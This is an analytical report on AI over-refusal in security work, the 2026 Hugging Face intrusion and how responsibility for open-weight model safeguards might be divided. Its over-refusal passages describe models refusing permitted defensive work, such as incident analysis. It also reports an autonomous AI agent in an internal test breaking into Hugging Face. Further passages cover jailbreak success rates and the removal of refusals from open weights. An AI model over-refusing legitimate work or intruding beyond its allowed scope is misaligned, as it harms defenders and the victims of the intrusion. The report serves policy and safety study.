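One can picture a model as scoring each request for suspicion and refusing any that score above a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more attackers but also refuses more legitimate users whose questions look similar.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests about malware, of which 100 come from attackers. The refusal rates in this example are invented:

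| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests refused | 60% | 90% |
| Legitimate requests refused | 2% | 15% |
| Attackers' requests answered | 40 | 10 |
| Legitimate requests refused (number) | 198 | 1,485 |

The strict threshold stops 30 more attackers' requests and refuses 1,287 more legitimate ones, or about 43 for each extra attack it stops. In general, if *q* is the share of requests that come from attackers, Δh the rise in the refusal rate for attackers and Δf the rise for legitimate users, that ratio is

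(1 − q)Δf / (qΔh)

If only one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, the same change of threshold causes the model to refuse about 433 legitimate requests for each attack it stops. That could still be worthwhile if the attack might start a pandemic, but it probably isn't if the attacker wanted an explanation found in any security textbook.

The calculation also assumes that a refused attacker gives up. If half of the extra 30 attackers switch to a model without refusals, the number of legitimate refusals per attack prevented doubles to about 86. Legitimate users can switch too, but their employers may not let them use a model of unknown origin with its refusals removed.

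### How researchers measure over-refusal

Röttger and colleagues created an early test, *XSTest* (2023), with 250 handwritten safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. One asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. A model should answer every question, so any refusal counts as an error. Cui, Chiang and colleagues report in *OR-Bench* (2024) that Meta's Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of them, so the test had become too easy for the best models.

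Cui and colleagues built a much larger test by automating the writing of prompts. Mixtral, a model with relatively few safety restrictions, produced harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each into five safe requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts. The researchers selected about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused, and added 600 toxic prompts so that a model couldn't score well by answering everything.

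On the full set of safe prompts, Claude 2.1 refused 73% and an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49%. Newer models generally refused fewer of them than their predecessors did.

Some of the "safe" prompts are probably harmful. Cui and colleagues put the share at 1.8% in an example based on their moderators' error rates. That hardly affects the results for 80,000 prompts, but it could matter more in the hard set, because the researchers chose that set from prompts that models had refused, which are more likely to be harmful.

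The more recent *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a set of 580 prompts and a second test that uses longer conversations. It marks the words likely to trigger a refusal and counts partial refusals separately. A vague answer can waste as much of a user's time as an outright refusal, so a yes-or-no count of refusals may understate the burden on users.

### Do more resistant models refuse more?

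In 2024, models that refused more toxic prompts usually refused more safe ones too. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates, where 1 would mean that both rates put the models in the same order. Claude models had the highest refusal rates for both kinds of prompt, while Mistral models accepted most prompts.

The toxic prompts in that comparison were plain requests, so the correlation doesn't directly measure resistance to jailbreaks. But Cui and colleagues also tested jailbreak defences and found that many worked well but caused far more over-refusal. This is better evidence that making a model resist jailbreaks also makes it refuse more legitimate requests, at least for protections that developers add to an existing model.

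Training can reduce the harm that refusals do to legitimate users. Zhang and colleagues' policy-trained Llama gave far more answers that were both helpful and permitted, with only a modest rise in breaches. Such training can't help much when permitted and forbidden requests call for the same answer, as they often do in cybersecurity.

### Refusals in security work

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, an AI data and testing company, studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for requests about making systems more secure, 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis.

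Models refused 21.8% of students' prompts that mentioned authorisation or a defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. When the researchers removed the claims, the rate fell to 13.7%. However, they seem to have reworded only prompts that a model had already refused, so the rate could not have risen. Repeating the original prompts might also have produced some answers.

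The study probably overstates refusals. A program counted a response as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of malware could easily contain either. In a sample of 200 responses, the program counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. A few of the requests, including one for a password-guessing tool, were also less clearly defensive than the study's title suggests.

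All three models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Llama's low refusal rate fits the broader pattern, since Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded against the same model 87% of the time. But one model can't establish the pattern, and none of these 2026 studies measured both over-refusal and resistance to attack.

For newer closed models, the clearest numbers come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak is the company's programme for vetted defenders. Its Blue tier removes the system-level safeguards that screen security requests, and its Red tier gives access to models trained to refuse less. OpenAI measured how often each option completed requests for advanced work, such as developing exploits and bypassing authentication:

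| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the system-level safeguards made almost no difference here, so nearly all of these refusals came from the model's own training. Most of this work is useful to attackers, and a developer may be right to refuse it to the general public, so the 98% figure is not necessarily the rate of over-refusal. The test also comes from a company promoting its own security programme, and covers harder requests than the malware analysis and incident response for which OpenAI recommends the Blue tier.

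OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can also block ordinary defensive cybersecurity work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across leading models.

Fewer over-refusal figures have been published for current open-weight models. Google gives no over-refusal rate for Gemma 4. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-development tasks, which suggests little over-refusal in security work, but this lack of refusals would also help an attacker.

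### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and left a log of more than 17,000 actions, too many for people to read quickly. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it used language models to reconstruct the attack, work out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of the usual days.

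Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with closed models through their commercial interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to the company's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of the attacker's encrypted code.

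Hugging Face complained that usage policies bound its investigators but not the attacker, whose identity it didn't yet know. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that its production system-level safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. The attacker had this freedom because it was running in a closed-model developer's internal test, so the case is poor evidence of what a criminal with an ordinary account could do.

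It is much better evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders in an emergency. Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models, so it has an interest in showing that they are useful, but it also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Two benefits of running the model in-house

Using GLM-5.2 solved the problem of refusals. It also meant that neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems, which the company describes as a second benefit. A deployer could get either benefit without the other:

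| Option | Would it analyse the attack? | Does the data stay in-house? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, ordinary access | Often not | No |
| Closed model, verified access | Probably, with some blocks | No |
| Self-hosted model with strict refusals | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Self-hosted GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes |

Keeping the data in-house is valuable even when a closed model would answer every question. An attack log can reveal customers' information and security weaknesses the company hasn't fixed. The victim may also not know who is responsible for the attack. If Hugging Face had sent the log to OpenAI for analysis, it would have given the evidence to the company whose models had attacked it.

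The case doesn't show that defenders need a model without refusals. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used, refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks in CAISI's tests. Hugging Face's investigators may have succeeded partly because no filter screened their exchanges with the model. Anthropic warns that its safety classifiers may interrupt malware analysis by ordinary users, so system-level safeguards may have caused at least some of the blocks on Opus and Fable. The blocked requests would help settle this, but Hugging Face hasn't published them.

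### Whether verified access would have served

Under verified access, a provider checks who a customer is and then relaxes its safeguards for them. A request alone doesn't show who sent it, so this check lets the provider refuse fewer defenders without answering more anonymous attackers. A dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account can still abuse the access.

OpenAI and Anthropic had such programmes before the attack. OpenAI offered vetted defenders fewer refusals from its classifiers. In mid-July, Anthropic had a free programme for Opus and Sonnet, open to professionals whose legitimate work was disrupted by Anthropic's safeguards. The programme didn't list Fable, one of the two models Hugging Face had tried, and required customers to let Anthropic retain their data.

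Anthropic expanded the programme in October. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the lowest of its three tiers now covers incident response and malware analysis. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and attest to certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, though an earlier October version of the page gave a target of seven business days. Either wait would be long for a company under attack, especially one that can finish the analysis in hours with its own model.

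Verified access would probably have removed many of the blocks if Hugging Face had obtained it beforehand, though approved customers may still meet some refusals. It is unclear from the disclosure whether Hugging Face had applied. Verified access would not have kept the data in-house, because the model runs outside customers' machines. That is still true, although some customers can now use the programme without Anthropic retaining their data, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store that data in cloud systems they control.

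Some defenders won't qualify. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A small company may also not think to apply until something has gone wrong. Keeping a capable, vetted model ready on one's own infrastructure, as Hugging Face advises, avoids these problems but requires hardware and staff that many small companies lack.

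Justin Sherman argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) that a US ban on Chinese open-weight models would have deprived an American company of the tool it used to defend itself. A ban would have ruled out GLM-5.2, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't compare that model with American open-weight models, so how much harm such a ban would do remains uncertain.

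### The July 2026 dispute

On 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a large group of companies published a letter supporting open weights. Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists Hugging Face, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the signatories, but not Anthropic. At the time, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

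The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. They also argue that openness helps people develop safeguards, because outside researchers can examine a model's behaviour and test improvements, whereas closed models can be misused or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

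Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He agreed that open weights expand access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and denied that Anthropic had ever sought to ban them. But he rejected the idea that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and considered the opposite "at least as likely". He worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. He wanted testing before release to settle such questions.

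The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. The signatories wrote that AI safety "may depend" on openness, which is weaker than the claim Amodei rejected. They didn't compare the benefits to defenders and attackers, or discuss biology. Amodei offered no evidence that open weights favour attackers in cybersecurity, and evidence about biology can't show that they do.

Both sides have commercial interests that match their arguments. Many signatories publish or host open-weight models, or sell the chips and cloud services that run them, while Anthropic sells access to closed models.

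### Evidence that would decide it

The signatories are right that outside researchers need weights to do some of the most useful work on safeguards, including the tests that showed how quickly defences against fine-tuning fail. Those tests also support Amodei's doubts, because researchers can find a weakness in a safeguard without having one that lasts. A safeguard developed on open weights that still worked after months of public attempts to remove it would be strong evidence for the letter.

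In cybersecurity, researchers could give experienced incident responders a recording of a real attack and randomly assign each of them an ordinary closed model, a closed model with verified access, or a self-hosted open-weight model. They could then compare how quickly and accurately each group reconstructed the attack. If the closed model with verified access did as well as the open-weight model, the case for open weights would rest more on privacy and availability than on refusals. Sherman similarly calls for tests based on the experience of working security staff.

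A matching trial would have professional testers attack a practice network with the same choice of models, including an open-weight model with its refusals removed. But outside the laboratory, the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how fast people fix the vulnerabilities that models find. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 vulnerabilities in one popular operating system's core that could let an attacker gain greater control. Those discoveries help defenders only after someone writes the fixes and users install them. After each major open-weight release, researchers could track whether the time to a widely installed fix shrinks faster than the time to a working attack. If it did, that would give the signatories' view considerable support.

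In biology, the most useful evidence would come from supervised laboratory trials with harmless organisms, comparing people who use a capable model without refusals to people who have only ordinary sources. We can't wait to see how often real attacks happen, because one success could be catastrophic and years without an attack would prove little. A small difference between the groups would weaken Amodei's example. If novices with the model could complete much more of the work, the question would be whether open weights speed up defence by a similar amount. Designing a vaccine faster wouldn't be enough if clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution still took most of the time.

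The alternative to open weights is to restrict the most dangerous capabilities to verified users, which would probably turn away fewer legitimate users in biology than in cyber defence. Almost every organisation with a computer network needs some cyber defence, and a verification programme will miss many of these organisations. Far fewer laboratories develop vaccines, and they are easier to identify.

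## Who should be responsible for safeguards: the arguments

A developer can reserve a dangerous capability for verified users, but once it publishes a model's weights, other people decide much of how the model is modified and used. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observed that there were no established norms for dividing responsibility for safety between the developer of an open-weight model and its users. Customers tend to expect a closed model to be safe in the way other products are, but it is less clear what they can expect of a model they downloaded for free.

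### What "responsible" can mean

A party is causally responsible for a harm if something it did, or failed to do, helped bring the harm about. If a criminal writes malware with a copy of a model that has been modified to remove its refusals, then the developer, the person who removed the refusals, the platform that distributed the modified copy and the criminal all contributed. Moral responsibility is narrower, because it also requires that the party knew or should have known what might happen, and could reasonably have acted otherwise. Legal responsibility is whatever a statute, contract or court imposes, and it doesn't always require fault. Under strict liability, a company has to pay for a harm even if it took every reasonable precaution.

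A duty to prevent harm is also different from liability for harm that has happened, and the two can fall on different parties. A host might have a duty to remove certain files without having to compensate everyone harmed by a file it missed. A deployer might have to compensate a customer for a fault that only the developer could have fixed.

Liability encourages care only if the victim can find the responsible party and that party can pay. It may be enough to make a shop careful about its chatbot. It would do little to deter someone who modifies a model anonymously, or to make a company guard against a pandemic whose damages no company could pay. For the gravest harms, the important question is therefore who has to take precautions beforehand.

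### The developer's control over training and release

The argument for holding the developer responsible has three premises:

1. Only the developer controls the original training and decides whether to publish the weights.
2. Nobody can undo publication, or add a safeguard to copies that other people already hold.
3. A party that alone can take a precaution against serious harm should take it if the cost is reasonable.

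The developer should therefore test the model, build in what protection it can, and withhold the weights if the remaining risk is too great.

The most serious objection is that much of the developer's work on safeguards is futile. If a stranger can remove a model's refusals in ten minutes, requiring developers to train them in seems to do little to stop the people most likely to cause harm. This is a good reason not to rely on refusals, but it doesn't undermine the developer's other duties. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training has lasted longer, and outsiders can't remove safeguards from a model that the developer never published. The objection is therefore a reason to shift the duty toward data filtering, testing and the release decision.

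*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) asks whether evaluations are better at detecting danger than at showing that a model is safe. Finding a dangerous ability is a reason to stop a release, but tests can miss such abilities. It is therefore fair to require a developer to test thoroughly, but not to guarantee that its model has none. This is an argument for limiting the developer's liability after a careful release, but the developer should still have to test.

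### The deployer's knowledge of the use

The case for the deployer starts from the fact that the same model can be almost harmless in one product and dangerous in another:

1. The risk depends heavily on who uses the model, for what, and with which tools.
2. The deployer knows these things and chooses most of them, while the developer usually knows none of them.
3. The deployer can add filters, restrict tools and close accounts, and can change all of these later.

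A company that connects a model to its payment system should be responsible for what the model does there. The company earns the profit from the product, so it is fairer for the company to pay for making the product safe.

However, many deployers are small companies that cannot judge a model's weaknesses. A developer that publishes a lightly safeguarded model with a sentence of advice may be leaving difficult work to the people least able to do it. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that developers state which safety practices they have carried out and which they leave to others. Deployers should then check what has been done and add what is missing, or negotiate for it. A large customer of a hosting service can realistically negotiate, but someone who downloads a model for free has nobody to negotiate with.

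Even so, a company that can't assess a model can choose not to give it access to payments, or buy a hosted service that comes with protections. The company's inexperience is a reason for the developer to give clear information, but it only partly excuses the company for ignoring that information. The argument also assumes that the deployer is honest, which isn't true of an attacker running the model at home.

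### Deliberate acts by modifiers and users

People do not usually blame the maker of a kitchen knife for a stabbing. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained this intuition by arguing that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally ends the causal responsibility of the first. Applied to open-weight models, the argument runs:

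1. Someone who strips out refusals, or uses a model for a crime, acts freely and knows what they are doing.
2. Such an act breaks the chain between earlier contributions and the harm.
3. So the modifier or the user is responsible, and the developer, host and deployer are not.

The second premise has a well-known exception. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a customer's house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief took the customer's jewellery. The court held the decorator liable because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. Refusals are likewise meant to prevent deliberate misuse, so a developer can't excuse the lack of any protection by saying that the misuse was deliberate.

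The decorator's case differs from the developer's in ways that help the developer. The decorator had a contract with the householder, and locking the door would probably have worked, whereas no developer yet has a safeguard that still works once the weights are public. The exception is therefore strongest for precautions that work, including not publishing the weights.

Even if the person who commits the crime deserves most of the blame, a careless developer can also deserve some.

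The argument doesn't cover people who do damage by accident. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish intentional misuse from "reckless use", which results from misguided or uninformed actions. They suggest that product-safety rules should also deal with recklessness, and that intentional misuse may call for public measures outside the model, such as biosecurity protocols. Rules can change what careless companies do, because those companies have staff, customers and a reputation to protect, but they have little effect on a criminal who has already decided to ignore them.

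### The host's control over distribution

Hosts arguably should act when a file poses a serious risk, because they can reduce that risk with little effort. A host knows which files it offers and can stop distributing one without retraining anything. Removing a file affects everyone who would have downloaded it later.

People can bypass platforms by passing model files to each other directly, but platforms have greater difficulty judging which models to restrict. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) reports that platforms have responded to demands for moderation with licences, restrictions on access and use, automated moderation and openly developed policies, and considers all of these important but limited. A model is harder to moderate than a video because, as the paper notes, AI systems can both "contain" content and be open-ended tools. A model with its safeguards removed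 may serve a novelist, a security researcher and a fraudster equally well, and a platform cannot tell from the file which of them will download it.

A host can act on the clearest cases without solving that problem for every model. Kapoor and colleagues consider it feasible and warranted to crack down on models tailored to making sexual images of people without their consent. Such a model has a narrow purpose that is often clear from its description. The argument for making hosts responsible is strong for these models, but weak for a general-purpose model whose refusals someone has removed.

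Hosts that run models for others can also see requests and close accounts. If a party's duties depend on what it can see and stop, these hosts should have many of the same duties as deployers.

### Calabresi's least-cost avoider

All four arguments are based on what a party can do, and they don't settle who should be responsible when several parties could have prevented the same harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered one answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that accident law should be fair and should also reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent, and to skip those that cost more.

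In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned this into a test. The court asks which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The court doesn't need to decide for itself whether a precaution was worthwhile, and the party it picks may have done nothing wrong.

For open-weight models, the answer depends partly on how many parties would have to repeat the same work. Suppose *N* companies build on one model, and each could run its own safety tests at cost *t*. The developer could instead make the tests unnecessary by spending *D* once. The developer is the cheaper avoider when

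N × t > D, or N > D/t

If each company would spend $5,000 on its own tests and the developer could do the work for all of them for $2 million (both figures are invented), having the developer do it is cheaper in total once more than 400 companies use the model. This is an argument for having the developer of a popular model produce what every company needs, such as documentation and a standard set of tests, even though each company could make its own for less than the developer would spend.

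The calculation assumes that the developer's work is sufficient for everyone. But a developer can't write a hospital's rules about patient records, and no developer, whatever its budget, can currently build refusals that survive deliberate removal. The least-cost avoider therefore differs from one risk to another, and it is a mistake to look for a single party responsible for "safety".

For cases where the cheapest avoider is hard to identify, Calabresi suggested placing the cost on the party best able to correct a mistaken choice of who bears it, by paying others to take precautions. A closed-model developer can do something similar through its contracts with customers, but a developer whose weights have been passed on several times by people it doesn't know has no contract with most of the people who use them.

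### Thompson's problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected blaming the person at the top, who may have had little control, and blaming the whole organisation, which lets every individual in it escape responsibility.

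Thompson proposed judging each official personally, by asking whether the official's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether they acted from excusable ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known. He also did not accept "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" as a complete excuse.

The supply chain for open-weight models involves even more parties and has no hierarchy. These parties often don't know each other, and each can point to another that was better placed to act. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might each contribute to such an attack.

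Making one party bear a cost may be efficient, but it doesn't show that the others behaved well. Thompson's approach prevents readers from taking Calabresi to imply otherwise. Even if a rule makes deployers pay for harm that occurs in their products, for instance, a developer that hid a known weakness can still be criticised.

### Three cases

**An unmodified model without filters.** A shop downloads a model, changes nothing and uses it to answer customers, with no filters or monitoring. A hostile user gets it to produce instructions for a fraud. The user is most to blame, but the shop could have prevented the harm most easily, by adding a filter and closing the account. The developer's responsibility depends on what it told people about the model. Meta strongly recommends additional guardrails for Muse Glimmer, so a shop that ignored that advice would have little excuse. If the developer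 had published nothing about safety, or had exaggerated the model's resistance to misuse, it would share the blame.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on ordinary customer-service records and doesn't notice that the model now refuses far fewer harmful requests. Nobody acted maliciously, so no deliberate act breaks the causal link between the developer and any resulting harm. But the company's ignorance is hard to excuse, because researchers have been publishing this effect since 2023. Sending the same harmful requests before and after the training would have revealed a large change with little effort. The company is therefore at fault, and it was also the party that could most easily have prevented the problem. The developer should still warn companies that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and could supply the test requests, which would spare thousands of companies the same work. If the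 company then sells the model, it should tell buyers what it changed, because they may assume that the original refusals are still there.

In the last case, a stranger removes a model's refusals and uploads the result to a platform, and someone downloads it and uses it in an attack. The stranger and the attacker acted deliberately and deserve most of the blame, but blaming them prevents nothing if nobody can identify them. Of everyone involved, the platform can probably restrict access most easily, because it can find many such files by searching for the name of the popular removal technique. This would only partly work, because uploaders can stop using the name and people can share files elsewhere.

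The developer can foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals, because people quickly do this to new models. No known method reliably prevents this, but the developer could have left some knowledge out of the model or kept the weights private. It is fair to judge the developer by whether publishing the weights was justified on the assumption that someone would remove the refusals, which depends on how much risk the model added.

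### Marginal risk and the growth of the developer's duty

Kapoor and colleagues measure the marginal risk of open-weight models against closed models or existing technologies such as web search. For a single release,

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

They propose six steps for assessing it. An analyst identifies a specific threat and the people behind it, then establishes how much risk already exists and what defences society has. The analyst then gathers evidence of how much risk the model adds, considers how easily new defences could reduce that added risk, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps and found six of them incomplete. They stress that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk. Some of the researchers worked at organisations that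 publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, and so had an interest in a high standard of proof.

Their own analysis found that marginal risk varied by threat. They judged it low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because such tools had existed for years and defenders used them too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent, because people could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person. The cybersecurity conclusion dates from February 2024 and assumes that better models won't dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Models are now much more capable, so that conclusion needs new evidence.

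The result also depends on what "without it" means. Compared with web search, a leading open-weight model may add a lot of risk. Compared with an equally capable open-weight model released last month, it adds almost nothing, even if both are dangerous. If *R₀* is the risk before a series of *n* releases and *Rₙ* the risk after them, the separate marginal risks add up to

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

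Each developer can correctly call its contribution small. This is the problem of many hands, spread over time. The defense that similar models are already available is a version of the excuse Thompson found incomplete.

The excuse that similar models are already available is weakest for the developer of the most capable open-weight model. Nobody else offers the same ability without enforceable safeguards, so the release changes what people can do. Misuse of a more capable model can also cause more harm, and later developers will use the release as the baseline for their own. These are good reasons for a developer's duty to grow with its model's capability, and to be heaviest when the model is more capable than anything already published.

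A more capable model also brings larger benefits, including to defenders. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't weigh benefits against risks, account for what is lost by not releasing a model, or cover risks nobody has thought of. The developer's duty to investigate and to justify the release therefore clearly grows with capability, but whether it should also withhold the model depends on what it finds.

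### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The gap between the best open-weight and closed models affects this reasoning, because it determines how long a new capability is available only with a provider's safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six months if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the earlier leading model's. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

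An earlier Epoch analysis found an average gap of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so by this measure the gap has grown slightly. It may also be wider than measured because, as Epoch notes, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, but adds that poor service from the companies running the open models could exaggerate the gap in private tests.

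The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute, reports that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

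The shorter estimates come from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months before it. The institute treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

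These results may not predict the next gap. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and doesn't know whether open-weight models will match them as quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. In that test, Kimi K3 set a new standard for open-weight models but was far behind the leading US models, and it did not refuse to help with exploit development.

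AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. This gives closed-model developers a duty too, because defenders can prepare only if they have access to those models. It also weakens a common defence of open releases, that closed models have had the same ability for months, because people used those models under monitoring that an open release removes.

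A model can add to marginal risk by being cheaper, even if it is no more capable than existing models. At advertised prices, AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 per run with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### Proposals for dividing the duties

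Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) comes closest to a full division of labour. For many of its safeguards, it names a main actor and a second one that should support or adapt the measure. In terms of the five roles, its main assignments are:

| Safeguard | Main responsibility | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Developer | Modifier |
| Testing for safety and misuse | Developer | Modifier, deployer |
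| Guidance and tools for those who build on the model | Developer | Modifier; hosts can make the guidance visible |
| Licence that forbids harmful uses | Developer | |
| Moderation of hosted models | Host | |
| Safeguards for a particular use | Modifier and deployer | |

This fits Calabresi's principle well because each measure generally goes to a party that can take it cheaply. Naming a second actor also reduces the chance that everyone leaves the job to someone else. But the guidance is voluntary and the table doesn't cover what happens when a party does nothing, so the guidance works best for organisations that already want to behave responsibly.

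Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's tested risk should determine how openly it is released. Most models would stay fully open. Government AI safety institutes would develop risk thresholds, and a model above a threshold but with clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, under arrangements like those for UK Biobank's medical data. Alternatively, it would stay in a controlled environment where researchers can use it without holding the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

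Supporters of a shared safety threshold argue mainly that each developer now sets its own. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, gives the example of gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested and compared with existing models before release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Supporters argue that a shared threshold would stop the least careful developer from setting the standard for everyone else.

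The middle tier is the weak point because a verified researcher who holds the weights can leak them, and one leak permanently moves the model to the open tier. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in 2023, as evidence that restrictions on who may have the weights are hard to enforce. The controlled environment is safer, but a model that never leaves it is not really open-weight.

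Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Dario Amodei argues the scheme would have to be global, including China, to work. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

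A common test would still burden open-weight developers more. If a closed model fails, its developer can add a filter or restrict accounts and try again, while an open-weight developer may have to retrain the model or keep the weights private. The extra burden reflects a real difference in risk, but it would also benefit Anthropic, which sells closed models. Independent testers and published thresholds would make the proposal easier to trust. The proposal also needs a rule for what happens after a bad result, and the tiers provide one.

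Controlling models where they are distributed requires the least agreement among developers. Gorwa and Veale think platforms could become a "careful, fair, and proportionate regulatory access point". Partnership on AI suggests that hosts handle reports of violations and, for models that meet specific criteria, review the documentation before upload. It warns that such reviews are poorly suited to software that changes constantly, and might turn a host from a neutral platform into a publisher. Reviewing documentation also wouldn't detect a dangerous model that is well documented.

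Hosting controls come too late to replace a decision before release, but they are more useful against altered versions that appear later, which tests of the original cannot cover. The release proposals are more useful for deciding whether to release the original model. For models near the frontier, the priority should therefore be pre-release testing with consequences for failure, and a named body should decide what result is good enough. For ordinary models, which are far more numerous, Partnership on AI's division of responsibility is probably sufficient, and the burden of a licensing system would outweigh its benefits.

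## What laws and licences require of each party

Partnership on AI's division of labour is voluntary, but laws already impose some of the same duties. The European Union has the most detailed rules, which depend mainly on how much computing power went into a model and whether someone supplies it commercially. The main state laws in the United States cover only the largest developers, and China mostly regulates services offered to its public. Removing a model's refusals is not in itself an offence under any of the laws discussed here, although some developers' licences forbid it.

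### What the AI Act asks of developers

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for models on the "provider", usually the developer. A company can be a provider even if it is based outside the EU and charges nothing. Under the European Commission's interpretation in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository is the provider, and the company that runs the repository is not.

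A developer can avoid this role by clearly excluding use of its model in the EU. Another company that then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider. A small deployer that hasn't read the terms could take on a provider's duties without knowing it.

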